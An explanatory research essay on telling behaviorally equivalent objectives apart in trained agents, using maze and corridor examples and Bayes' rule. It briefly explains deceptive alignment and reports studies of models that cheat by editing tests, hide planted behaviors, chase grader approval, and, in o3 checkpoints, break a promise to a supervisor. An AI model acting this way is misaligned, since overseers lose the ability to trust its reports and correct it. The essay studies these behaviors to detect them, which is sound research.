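# Using internal goal representations to choose between behaviorally equivalent objectives

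## Objectives, trained agents and evidence from inside a network

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A trained agent often acts as though it has a goal, and knowing that goal would help predict what the agent will do in new surroundings. But its behavior may fit more than one goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which they placed in the upper right corner of every training maze. The mouse may have learned to reach either the cheese or the corner, and its behavior in the training mazes can't show which, because both objectives lead to the same moves.

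An *objective* is what someone takes an agent's behavior to aim at, written as a reward function where the argument needs mathematics. Two objectives are *behaviorally equivalent* over a range of situations when they predict the same behavior throughout that range, so any claim of equivalence has to name the range. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are equivalent over mazes with the cheese in the corner, but they predict different behavior when the cheese is elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse headed for the corner.

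Researchers can inspect every number inside an artificial network, which suggests another way to choose between the objectives. The network may contain something that tracks the cheese, or something that tracks the corner, and finding it might favor one objective even on the mazes where both predict the same moves. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, have not settled whether that inference is sound.

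### States, rewards and values

*Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning defines the standard terms. A *state* s is a complete description of the world at one moment. In the mouse's case, it includes the walls, the mouse's square and the square with the cheese. An *action* a is a choice open to the agent, here a step in some direction. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The trained network is a policy that takes a picture of the maze as input and outputs a probability for each move.

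The *reward* R(s, a, s′) is the number that goes with passing from state s, by way of action a, to the next state s′. In the maze a natural choice is 1 for the step that reaches the cheese and 0 for every other step. A *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come, and the *return* adds up the discounted rewards along a whole run:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

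An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy π from then on:

V_π(s) = E_π[G | s₀ = s]

The value of taking a particular action first, and following the policy afterward, is

Q_π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′)]

and the *advantage* of that action is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state:

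A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

If a mouse follows the best policy in a straight corridor that ends at the cheese, and γ = 0.9, the value is 1 at one step from the cheese, 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at three. From two steps away, a step forward has an advantage of 0 because the policy would take that step anyway. A step back has Q = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so its advantage is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171.

If the reward is given for reaching the corner instead, none of these numbers change as long as the cheese lies in the corner. Many agents compute an explicit estimate of value. Langosco and colleagues, for example, used a design with an "actor" that picks moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. Even a perfect readout of the critic on training mazes would fit both objectives equally well. The critic's estimate could depend on the sight of the cheese or on the position of the corner. To find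 out which, a researcher has to vary one while holding the other fixed, either in the picture or in the network's intermediate numbers.

### The training reward and the objective a network represents

The mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese, but it may have learned to pursue something else. During training, the learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. The network itself receives only the pixels of the maze, and after training, researchers could delete the reward function without changing how the mouse runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that once training ends, a network's behavior depends on the computation training left behind and no longer on the objective that selected it. Many different computations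 would have scored well on the training mazes.

Their paper distinguishes three objectives. The *base objective* is the criterion that training applies, which for a reinforcement-learning agent is the training reward. The *mesa-objective* is an objective that the network uses to choose among possible outputs. The *behavioral objective* is the one that the network's behavior appears to optimize. An ideal observer would find it by inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function that explains observed behavior. The mouse's training reward is for cheese, but its behavior in training fits either the cheese or the corner as the objective. The network may represent either of these, a mixture of them, or nothing that should be called an objective.

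### Learned planners

That last possibility is serious because Hubinger and colleagues set a demanding standard. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. When training produces a network that runs this kind of search, they call it a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta". A plainer name is *learned planner*.

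Under this definition, whether a network has a mesa-objective depends on its internal computation. One network might work out routes through the maze and rank them by where they end. Another might follow a set of reflexes, such as a preference for turning up or right at a junction. In principle, the two could make the same moves in every maze that anyone tried. Only the network that searches has a mesa-objective, and nobody could identify it from inputs and outputs alone.

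Knowing that an agent performs a search also doesn't tell us what the search is for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. On all the training mazes, a reward for reaching a door is the same as a reward for reaching something red. An agent that learned either objective would do equally well until it met a maze with a blue door and other red objects.

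In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a somewhat looser criterion. They say a policy plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of the current state, of what follows from each action, and of reward. PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and uses the reward model to estimate the reward each would earn, so its objective can be located in that model. The mouse's network has no separate planning module, so any plans and goals would have to be implicit in its weights and activations. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much such networks plan. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough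 structure to have a coherent objective, but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

Much of the interest in learned planners comes from concern about what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A planner might model the training objective well enough to satisfy it as a means to some other end. As long as doing so served that end, the planner would behave in training like one that had adopted the intended objective.

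### Behavioral tests and planted answers

In a maze, moving the cheese is much easier than examining the network's internals, and it is the sensible thing to try first. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, maximizes utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly, and if the observer can design the environments. They doubt that agents built on language models meet those conditions.

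Even in simple games, it can be hard to tell which objective an agent has learned. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. That fits both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end", and they had to run further experiments to decide between the two. Some candidate objectives may remain indistinguishable however long we watch the agent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations.

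With language models, the rival objectives are more worrying than reaching cheese or a corner. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Stating a different grading rule in the prompt may not distinguish them, since a capable model can recognize the test and adjust its behavior. The researchers therefore train two copies of a model on invented documents, giving each copy an opposite account of what the grader rewards, and compare their behavior. This is still a behavioral test, but it varies the model's beliefs, whereas the maze experiment varied the position of the cheese.

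Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose optimization targets they already knew. Methods that look inside a network need the same kind of check, perhaps even more. The objective of an ordinary trained network isn't known in advance, so if a method returns "reach the corner", researchers can't tell whether that answer is right or only plausible. They therefore build networks with a *planted objective*, one they train or build in themselves so that they know the right answer beforehand. A model given a known trait for this purpose is called a *model organism*, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, argued for making such models partly because there was hardly any strong empirical evidence about the most worrying failures, especially deceptive ones.

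*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent example, a benchmark of 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was further trained not to disclose it. An automated investigator questions a model, sometimes with tools for examining its internals, and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if a separate language model judges that any of the guesses captures the planted behavior. To confirm that the planting had worked, the researchers checked that each model showed its behavior more strongly than the original model did. This check is reasonable for a planted behavior but would be weak for a planted objective. For example, if researchers tried to plant "reach the cheese" by rewarding a mouse for reaching cheese that always lay in the corner, a mouse that had learned "reach the corner" would also pass.

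### Tools for looking inside

When the network receives a picture of a maze, each layer computes a list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the *activations*. The weights stay fixed after training while the activations change with every input, so anything the network computes about a particular maze has to pass through the activations.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as which square the cheese is on, from a network's activations. Arghal and colleagues use probes to look for a language model's position, goal location and planned moves as it navigates a grid. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

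Researchers can also change a network's activations while it runs by adding or subtracting a direction called a *steering vector*. Sheshadri and colleagues compute theirs as the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, then add it at a single layer. If behavior shifts as expected, the direction has some causal effect on it, although a strong enough edit may push the network into a state it never reaches on its own.

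*Activation patching* replaces some of a network's activations on one input with its activations on another. (*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the term as a synonym for "interchange intervention", and some writers call it "resampling".) For example, the replacements might come from a maze with the cheese in a different place. If the mouse then heads for that place, the patched activations carried the cheese's location and later layers used it.

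A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. A complete circuit from the input picture to the chosen move could show whether the network compares future outcomes and, if so, what standard it uses to rank them. This is close to what "representing an objective" should mean. But circuits are laborious to find, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that researchers have so far chosen tasks that are simple to define and study.

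### Choosing an objective and scoring the choice

Can evidence of this kind distinguish between objectives that predict the same behavior over a stated range? *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking for goals in a network's internals assumes they are encoded there, whereas networks do not encode goals directly and can realize the same goal in many ways. Anyone who disagrees needs to explain what a cheese-seeking network should look like inside and how a corner-seeking one would differ.

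Even if a network's internals can provide evidence for choosing between behaviorally equivalent objectives, it doesn't follow that a benchmark should reward methods for making that choice. Suppose researchers try to plant the objective "reach the cheese" by training a mouse in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, and a method reports "reach the corner". The method gets a perfect score if the benchmark counts only moves in the training mazes. If the benchmark counts agreement with the network's internals, the score depends on what the network learned, which may not be what the researchers meant to plant. The wrong objective does no harm to someone who only wants to predict the mouse's moves in similar mazes, but it does harm someone who plans to move the cheese. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity between reward functions is harmless when every candidate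 leads to the same result in the use at hand.

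## When different objectives produce the same behavior

"Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" produce the same behavior only in the training situations, so one maze with the cheese away from the corner is enough to tell them apart. Other pairs are harder to tell apart, and some can't be told apart by any behavioral test.

Some objectives predict the same behavior for every input in one environment. An *environment* is everything in the setup apart from the reward: the states, the actions, the discount and the *transition rules*, which determine what each action leads to. In the mouse's environment, a step moves the mouse one square unless a wall is in the way. A researcher could try every placement of mouse and cheese, record every move, and still have two objectives that predict all of them. The researcher could then change the rules, perhaps by adding a trapdoor that drops the mouse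 elsewhere in the maze. The two objectives often predict different moves under the new rules.

Other objectives produce the same behavior in every environment, so no behavioral test can distinguish them. Amin and Singh (2016) argue in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such objectives are only different representations of the same incentives. That answer is enough for someone who cares only about behavior, but not for someone who looks inside the network, because the network may compute numbers that match one representation and not the other.

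### Shaping the reward in a corridor

The best-known way to change a reward without changing the best behavior is *potential shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies under any transition rules and any starting states, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount. It starts from a *potential* Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. The numbers can be anything, except that a *terminal* state, where the run ends, must have potential 0. The new reward is

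R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

So the agent collects a payment on entering a state with high potential and gives it back on leaving.

An agent can move left or right along a corridor of three squares, ordered A, B, G. Moving left from A hits a wall and leaves the agent at A, and G is terminal. The discount factor is 0.9. R₁ gives a reward of 10 for entering G and 0 for any other step. The shaping uses the potential Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 4 and Φ(G) = 0.

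| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6 |
| B to G | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = 6 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 |
| A to A (into the wall) | 0 | 0 |

Read as descriptions of what an agent is after, these look quite different. R₁ is about G and nothing else. Under R₂, getting to B is worth something in itself, and going back from B is something to avoid. But the returns tell another story:

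| Run | Return under R₁ | Return under R₂ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, G | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, G | 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 | 3.6 − 3.6 + 2.916 + 4.374 = 7.29 | 0 |
| B, G | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| B, A, B, G | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | −4 + 3.24 + 4.86 = 4.1 | −4 |
| B, A, then A forever | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Every run from A has the same return under both rewards, and every run from B has a return exactly 4 lower under R₂. The reason is that payments and charges cancel. When the agent enters B, it receives 0.9 × 4, and when it leaves on the next step it pays back 4, which the discount by then has reduced to 0.9 × 4. Only the starting state imposes a charge that no earlier payment balances. At the other end of the run nothing is left over, since a terminal state has potential 0 and in an endless run the discount shrinks the last term to nothing. For any run that starts in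 s₀,

G₂ = G₁ − Φ(s₀)

Because the agent doesn't choose where it starts, it only compares runs from the same square, and those runs have the same order and the same gaps between them under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that the value of a state and the value of each action there drop by the same Φ(s), which leaves every advantage unchanged. This is stronger than having the same best policy, because an agent whose mistakes depend on how much reward they lose will also make the same mistakes under R₁ and R₂.

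### What an agent's mistakes can reveal

How much we can infer about a reward from behavior depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions. Inverse reinforcement learning has three standard assumptions about this, called *behavioral models*. An *optimal* agent takes only the best actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A is the advantage under optimal play and β controls how strongly the agent favors the best action. A *maximum-causal-entropy* agent maximizes its reward plus α times a bonus for randomness at each step, so it allows for its own future randomness. Skalse and Abate describe a traveler who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because less can go wrong on the direct train.

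Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to the reward each kind of agent leaves undetectable in a fixed environment. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy agents there are two, potential shaping and what they call *S′-redistribution*, and any combination of them. S′-redistribution moves reward around among the states that might follow an action while keeping the expected reward of the action the same:

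E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)] for every state s and action a

Suppose the floor at A is slippery, so that a step right reaches B 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent at A. A reward of 1 for reaching B and 0 for slipping averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0.5 for reaching B and 2 for slipping. The agent must choose before it knows whether it will slip, so both rewards give it the same reason to step right.

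When the floor is dry, each action has only one possible result, so reward can only be redistributed among steps that never happen. For example, suppose R₄ is the same as R₁ except for a penalty of 100 for going directly from A to G. That step never happens in this corridor, so nobody could discover the penalty by watching the agent there.

An optimal agent leaves much more open. The undetectable changes are now the *optimality-preserving transformations*. R₂ counts as one of these changes to R₁ if there is some function Ψ on states such that

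E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R₁. In other words, one can make up a new value for every state and then set the rewards however one likes, as long as the old best actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short.

For example, let R₃ give a reward of 1 for every step right and −1 for every step left. With Ψ(A) = 1.9, Ψ(B) = 1 and Ψ(G) = 0, the condition holds because a step right from A gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and a step left from B gives −1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 0.71, which is less than 1. The objective behind R₃ is "move right" and the one behind R₁ is "reach G", but an optimal agent goes right from every square under either. This is the same ambiguity as in the coin game, except that it holds at every square of the corridor and not only on the runs included in training.

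An agent that makes mistakes would give the answer away. Under R₁, a wrong step from A costs 0.9 in return and a wrong step from B costs 1.9. Under R₃, the costs are 1.19 and 0.29. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would go left as follows:

| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ ("reach G") | 29% | 13% |
| R₂ (R₁ with shaping) | 29% | 13% |
| R₃ ("move right") | 23% | 43% |

A different β would change the percentages, but the R₁ agent would never err more often at B than at A, the R₃ agent would never err more often at A than at B, and R₁ and R₂ would still be indistinguishable.

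That only works if the assumption about mistakes is right. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model can have the wrong β and still recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly, but can't be wrong about anything else in the model. If the observer only needs the correct optimal policies, it is enough that the agent sometimes tries every action and takes the best ones most often. A trained network might not do even that. The mouse may turn the wrong way at a junction because few training mazes had one like it, and an observer who treats the error as evidence about reward will draw the wrong conclusion.

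Skalse and colleagues' result for optimal agents is a best case because it assumes the agent takes each of the equally good actions some of the time. Suppose two routes to the cheese are the same length and the mouse always takes the left one. An observer can't tell whether the mouse is indifferent and breaks ties by a fixed habit, or gets slightly more reward on the left. An observer who sees only complete runs learns even less, because an optimal agent never visits large parts of the maze, and the rewards there could vary widely without affecting its path.

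### Separating objectives with new environments

Some of these ambiguities disappear when the environment changes. If someone reverses the corridor so that G lies to the left, an agent that pursues R₁ turns around, while an R₃ agent walks into a wall. If someone builds a shortcut so that a step right from A leads straight to G, the R₁ agent takes it, but the R₄ agent stays at A to avoid the penalty. On the slippery floor, raising the chance of slipping to 50% makes one reward average 0.5 and the other 1.25.

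Shaping, by contrast, preserves the optimal policies under all transition rules, but this depends on the discount. If Φ(B) is 200 instead of 4, a step from A to B gives a reward of 180 and a step from B to G gives −190. With a discount of 0.9, the run from A to G still has a return of 180 − 171 = 9. With the same rewards but a discount of 0.99, the return is 180 − 188.1 = −8.1, so an agent does better by staying at A. Under R₁, an agent with a discount of 0.99 would still go to G.

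The table gathers these results. "Noisy" covers both Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy agents, and the last two columns are about optimal policies.

| Change to the reward | Same optimal policies here? | Same noisy policies here? | Still the same under new transition rules? | Still the same under a new discount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
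| S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Multiplying by a positive number | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | Yes | No | Not always | Not always |

This makes it risky to infer a reward in one environment and use it in another. Skalse and Abate show that the inferred reward can have the wrong optimal policies after any change in the transition rules, however small, and that in nearly all environments this can also happen after a small change in the discount. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits all the original behavior can have any expected values at the states and actions where the transition rules differ. But if rival objectives so easily lead to different behavior in new environments, an experimenter should be able to rule out many of them by watching the agent in a few well-chosen ones.

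Amin and Singh work out how much an experimenter can learn about an agent's reward by observing it in different environments. In their setup, the experimenter picks an environment, sees the agent's complete optimal policy there, and then picks another. Each policy implies a set of linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy, so each experiment rules out some possible rewards. They divide the remaining ambiguity into *experimental* unidentifiability, which better experiments could remove, and *representational* unidentifiability, which no experiment could remove.

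If reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in, two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment only if one is the other multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, much as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the experimenter can impose any transition rules, a logarithmic number of environments is enough to recover the reward up to this scaling and shift.

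A simple example shows why so few tests can be enough. Say a mouse gets the most reward on a square with cheese, which we score as 1, and the least on an empty square, which we score as 0. We want to find the score of a square with water. The mouse chooses between two levers, each of which moves it permanently. One takes it to the water, and the other takes it to the cheese with probability p and otherwise to the empty square. If the mouse chooses water when p is 0.5, water must score at least 0.5, and the next test can use 0.75. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices locate the score to within about a thousandth. Amin and Singh show that when the experimenter must choose from a fixed set of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to the best possible strategy.

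Amin and Singh's list omits shaping because they assume that reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. R₂ violates this assumption, since it gives −4 for arriving at A from B and 0 for arriving at A from A. Whether R₁ and R₂ are rival candidates therefore depends on which kinds of reward function one considers. Adding a constant to every reward preserves behavior in Amin and Singh's setting because a run never ends, so every policy collects the same extra reward. In the corridor, a run ends at G, and adding 2 to every step would make staying at A forever better than walking to G, with a return of 20 instead of 12.8.

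A reward that is the same in all states makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behavior in any number of environments. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to succeed only when the agent's reward isn't constant. This assumption might not hold for a trained network, which could be a collection of reflexes with no objective to find.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

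Amin and Singh's agent also acts optimally in each new environment from the start, so it must already have a correct model of the new rules. The mouse is different because its network has only seen ordinary mazes. If it behaves strangely around levers and trapdoors, that may be because of its objective or because it hasn't learned what they do.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an agent's unknown beliefs can limit predictions of its behavior. They assume that the agent has a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses whatever that model predicts will work best. Two more assumptions make prediction easier. The observer can see the quantity the agent maximizes, so the objective is known, and the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of all its actions in the training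 environment. The observer must then predict what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has watched it.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to maximize an outcome Y that is either 0 or 1. A patient's blood pressure Z, also 0 or 1, affects the outcome. In the training data, two patients in five have Z = 1, and the average outcome is 0.4 with treatment 0 and 0.6 with treatment 1. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that sets Z to 1. Two world models both reproduce the training data exactly but make different predictions for these new patients. In one, the average outcome is 0.2 with treatment 0 and 0.8 with treatment 1. In the other, it is 0.8 with treatment 0 and 0.4 with treatment 1. The AI could have learned either model, so we can't tell from its past behavior which treatment it will choose.

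We can learn from the data how the treatments work for the two in five patients who had Z = 1 anyway. For the other three in five, nobody has seen what happens when a drug changes their blood pressure, so a world model can include any outcomes for them. If treatment 1 failed for all of them and treatment 0 worked for all of them, treatment 1 would average 0.4 and treatment 0 would average 0.8. If the reverse were true, treatment 1 would average 1 and treatment 0 would average 0.2. The difference in favor of treatment 1 is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. This range is narrower than the −1 to 1 we would have without data, but it includes zero.

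Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of calculation is exact for interventions that hold some variables fixed. The observer can rule out an action if the bounds show that it is certainly worse than another. Otherwise, there are always two world models that fit everything observed but differ on whether the action is best. Predictions are therefore safer when the new condition was already common in training. If Z had been 1 for nearly all of the original patients, the unknown part would be small and the data might be enough to decide between the treatments.

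This complicates what Amin and Singh's experiments can show about a trained network, though it doesn't contradict them, since they watch the agent in each new environment instead of predicting what it will do there. Behavior in a new environment depends on both the agent's objective and its beliefs, so either could explain a surprising result. A mouse that runs past the cheese to the corner may be pursuing the corner, or it may be pursuing the cheese but, after training on thousands of mazes with cheese in the corner, its network registers the cheese as being there whatever the picture shows.

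### Changing what a model believes

If beliefs and objectives both shape behavior, an experimenter can also hold the situation fixed and change a belief. The experiment on grader-pleasing models, also described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), does this with invented articles, memos and textbooks. These documents cover only what people or graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so that a model can't simply copy the behavior from them.

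Teaching a model one new belief isn't enough to show whom it is trying to please. Suppose the documents claim that graders reward Python list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, over longer for-loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be writing them for the users. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials on model organisms trained to please a known party. The organisms changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One organism, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

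So the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers some feature f and that another party, D, prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and D opposes it) − (rate of f when the grader opposes f and D prefers it)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader when it has to choose. D can be the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation, which serves as a control because it should matter little in coding. The features are deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that a model has no other strong reason to prefer one.

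To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the right party for all three. The grader-pleasing organism had a gap of 81 percentage points in favor of the grader over the users. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing organism's gaps slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to the organism rather than the measurement, because the original model already favored the grader and training had instilled the new preference only weakly. They may well be right, since training did move the gaps toward the users. But if the preference was only partly instilled, these results can't show whether the method would have detected a fully instilled one.

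A more independent check used two models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in favor of the grader, measured on comprehensions, rose from 33 to 86 points in the gpt-oss-120b model and from 2 to 15 in the Kimi K2.5 model. Redwood separately had the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had absorbed the training more deeply.

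The most striking results come from versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its work without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap in favor of the grader also grew over the run on the trivial coding features, while the gaps between other parties changed little. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. If it had simply been worse at keeping promises, the choice of documents shouldn't have mattered so much.

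One reason for caution is that the extra training produces a new model, while the conclusion is about the original. The method therefore relies on the documents changing the intended belief and little else. The researchers had to refine the documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably. Finding no gap in an unfamiliar model could mean either that the model doesn't follow its grader or that the training failed to instill the belief. In addition, the o3 results come from a single training run.

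Even a perfectly reliable test that changes a model's beliefs would fail to distinguish some objectives. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might seek approval to avoid modification and protect some other aim. Both would follow the grader for as long as it had power over them, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both. Changing beliefs can't distinguish R₁ from R₂ either. Shaping preserves the optimal policies under all transition rules, including any that an agent could believe to be true.

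## How an internal difference can favor one objective, and the objections

In the corridor, an agent that pursues R₁ and an agent that pursues R₂ make the same moves and the same mistakes, so any evidence about which reward an agent pursues would have to come from inside its network. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence, shows what kind of evidence would be needed.

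### Bayes' rule for two objectives

Let P(R₁) be the probability, before anyone looks at the evidence, that a network pursues R₁. After observing its behavior and its internals, the odds of R₁ against R₂ are

[P(R₁) / P(R₂)] × [P(behavior | R₁) / P(behavior | R₂)] × [P(internals | R₁) / P(internals | R₂)]

where the last fraction compares only networks that behave as this one does. If the two objectives are behaviorally equivalent over the situations observed, the middle fraction is 1 and drops out:

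posterior odds = prior odds × P(internals | R₁) / P(internals | R₂)

The remaining fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more likely these internals are if the network pursues R₁ than if it pursues R₂.

Suppose a researcher has a mouse trained in mazes with cheese in the corner and hasn't yet watched it run in any other maze. She feeds the network pictures of mazes with the cheese in other places, looks only at an early layer, and finds activations that track the cheese's position. If 80% of cheese-seeking networks would have such activations and only 20% of corner-seeking ones would, the likelihood ratio is 4. If she started at even odds, she should be 80% confident that the mouse seeks cheese. If she started at nine to one in favor of the corner, the odds for cheese become four to nine, and she should be only 31% confident.

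But a corner-seeking network might also track the cheese, because the cheese marked the corner in training. If 80% of corner-seeking networks also have these activations, the ratio is 1 and the discovery favors neither objective, however carefully she made it.

The 80% and the 20% come from a *linking assumption*, a claim about what a network that pursues a given objective should look like inside. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that inference from behavior needs a similar assumption. They split an agent into a reward R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, biases and blunders included. The probability of a policy π given a reward is then

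P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

with the sum running over all planners. Without some view of which planners are likely, this probability is undefined. The same goes for internals, where the sum runs over all the designs by which a network could pursue R.

Prior odds are easier to obtain for some pairs of objectives than for others. For the cheese and the corner, someone who knows how the network was trained can base well-founded odds on experience with similar training. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent in the coin game learned the intended objective much more often when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that training on levels chosen because the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return is more robust against unintended goals than training on random levels.

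That kind of experience doesn't help with R₁ and R₂, because nobody has ever seen an agent's behavior reveal which of the two it had. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity is also a poor guide to the objective when the planner is unknown. For an agent that always goes right, one very short description is that it has no objective and its planner outputs "right" whatever the reward. Another is that it gets a reward for each move it makes and its planner picks the largest immediate reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward turns a mouse that likes cheese and is good at getting it into one that hates cheese and always fails to avoid it, and this description is about as simple as the sensible one.

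Finding a circuit inside the network that works out the consequences of each move would count against the planner that always outputs "right". It wouldn't rule out the reversed description, because a circuit that picks the largest of several numbers fits both "choose the best" and, if we relabel the numbers, "choose the worst". A linking assumption has to fix the labels by convention.

### Values and advantages in the corridor

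For R₁ and R₂, a linking assumption might say that the network works out how much reward to expect from each square. The two rewards then call for different numbers:

| | Under R₁ | Under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 9 | 9 |
| Value of B | 10 | 6 |
| Q for stepping right from A | 9 | 9 |
| Q for walking into the wall at A | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Q for stepping right from B | 10 | 6 |
| Q for stepping back from B | 8.1 | 4.1 |
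| Advantage of the wrong move at A | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Advantage of the wrong move at B | −1.9 | −1.9 |

If the network uses a number for B that is higher than its number for A, that favors R₁. If the number for B is lower, that favors R₂. A researcher who could read all the Q-values could even recover the reward, because in a corridor without chance events

R(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

For the step back from B to A, this gives 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 in the first column and 4.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −4 in the second, the rewards that R₁ and R₂ assign to that step. Skalse and colleagues prove that Q-values determine a reward up to S′-redistribution. In this corridor, the only rewards this leaves undetermined are those for steps that never happen, so even a complete set of Q-values couldn't reveal R₄'s penalty for jumping from A to G.

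A network that computes only advantages doesn't help in this way, because the last two rows are identical. Skalse and colleagues point out that anything computed from an ambiguous quantity is at least as ambiguous, so no analysis of the advantages could recover the difference. A policy needs only advantages. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses its moves by their advantages alone.

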